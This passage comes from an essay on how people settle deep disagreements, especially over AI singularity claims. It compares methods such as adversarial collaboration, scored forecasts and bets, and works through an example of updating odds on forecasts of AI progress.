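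The literature on deep disagreement itself shows how slowly the process can work, since philosophers have clarified the question over decades but still disagree about the answer. Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal logic*, replied to Fogelin within a year that there was no cause for alarm. Henderson (2020) discussed a different reading, on which Fogelin was mainly concerned with the role of common ground in argument. Arroyo (2024), in *What are Deep Disagreements?*, argued that Fogelin had mixed two models of deep disagreement without noticing.

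### Comparing the methods

| Method | Effect on people's beliefs | What it clarified | Does it need a date and a measurable outcome? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial collaboration | Small changes, partly due to outside events | What each side would count as evidence | Yes, for the cruxes |
| Scored forecasts | A reason to trust some people more about capabilities | Who expected faster progress | Yes |
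| Bet with conclusions stated first | Committed Christiano to specific changes | How much the result should matter | Yes |
| Joint statement | No clear change on the main dispute | Which beliefs and policies both sides share | Only for its forecasts |
| Peer review | Slow and hard to trace | Errors and ambiguous terms | No |

Karnofsky's change of mind, which came from years of reading and conversation, was larger than any these methods produced. It did not require any forecast to come true first, but a change like that is hard to bring about on purpose.

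Forecasts and bets are easier to check, but singularity claims can seldom be scored. Many have no date, or one decades away, and "a break in human history" has no agreed measure. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people will necessarily recognise artificial general intelligence even after someone has built it. Disputants can still test predictions about the steps along the way. Suppose a believer gives a 60 percent chance that Anthropic's models will improve markedly faster in 2027 than in 2026, and a sceptic gives it 20 percent. The odds of the believer's view being right rather than the sceptic's would triple if the models did improve that much faster, and halve if they didn't.

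Before the year began, they would have to choose the benchmark, define "markedly", and write down how the answer would change their probabilities for both the weak and the strong version. One year of faster progress should raise the probability of the weak version much more than that of the strong version. To test the strong version, they would need to repeat the exercise for as long as the acceleration lasted.
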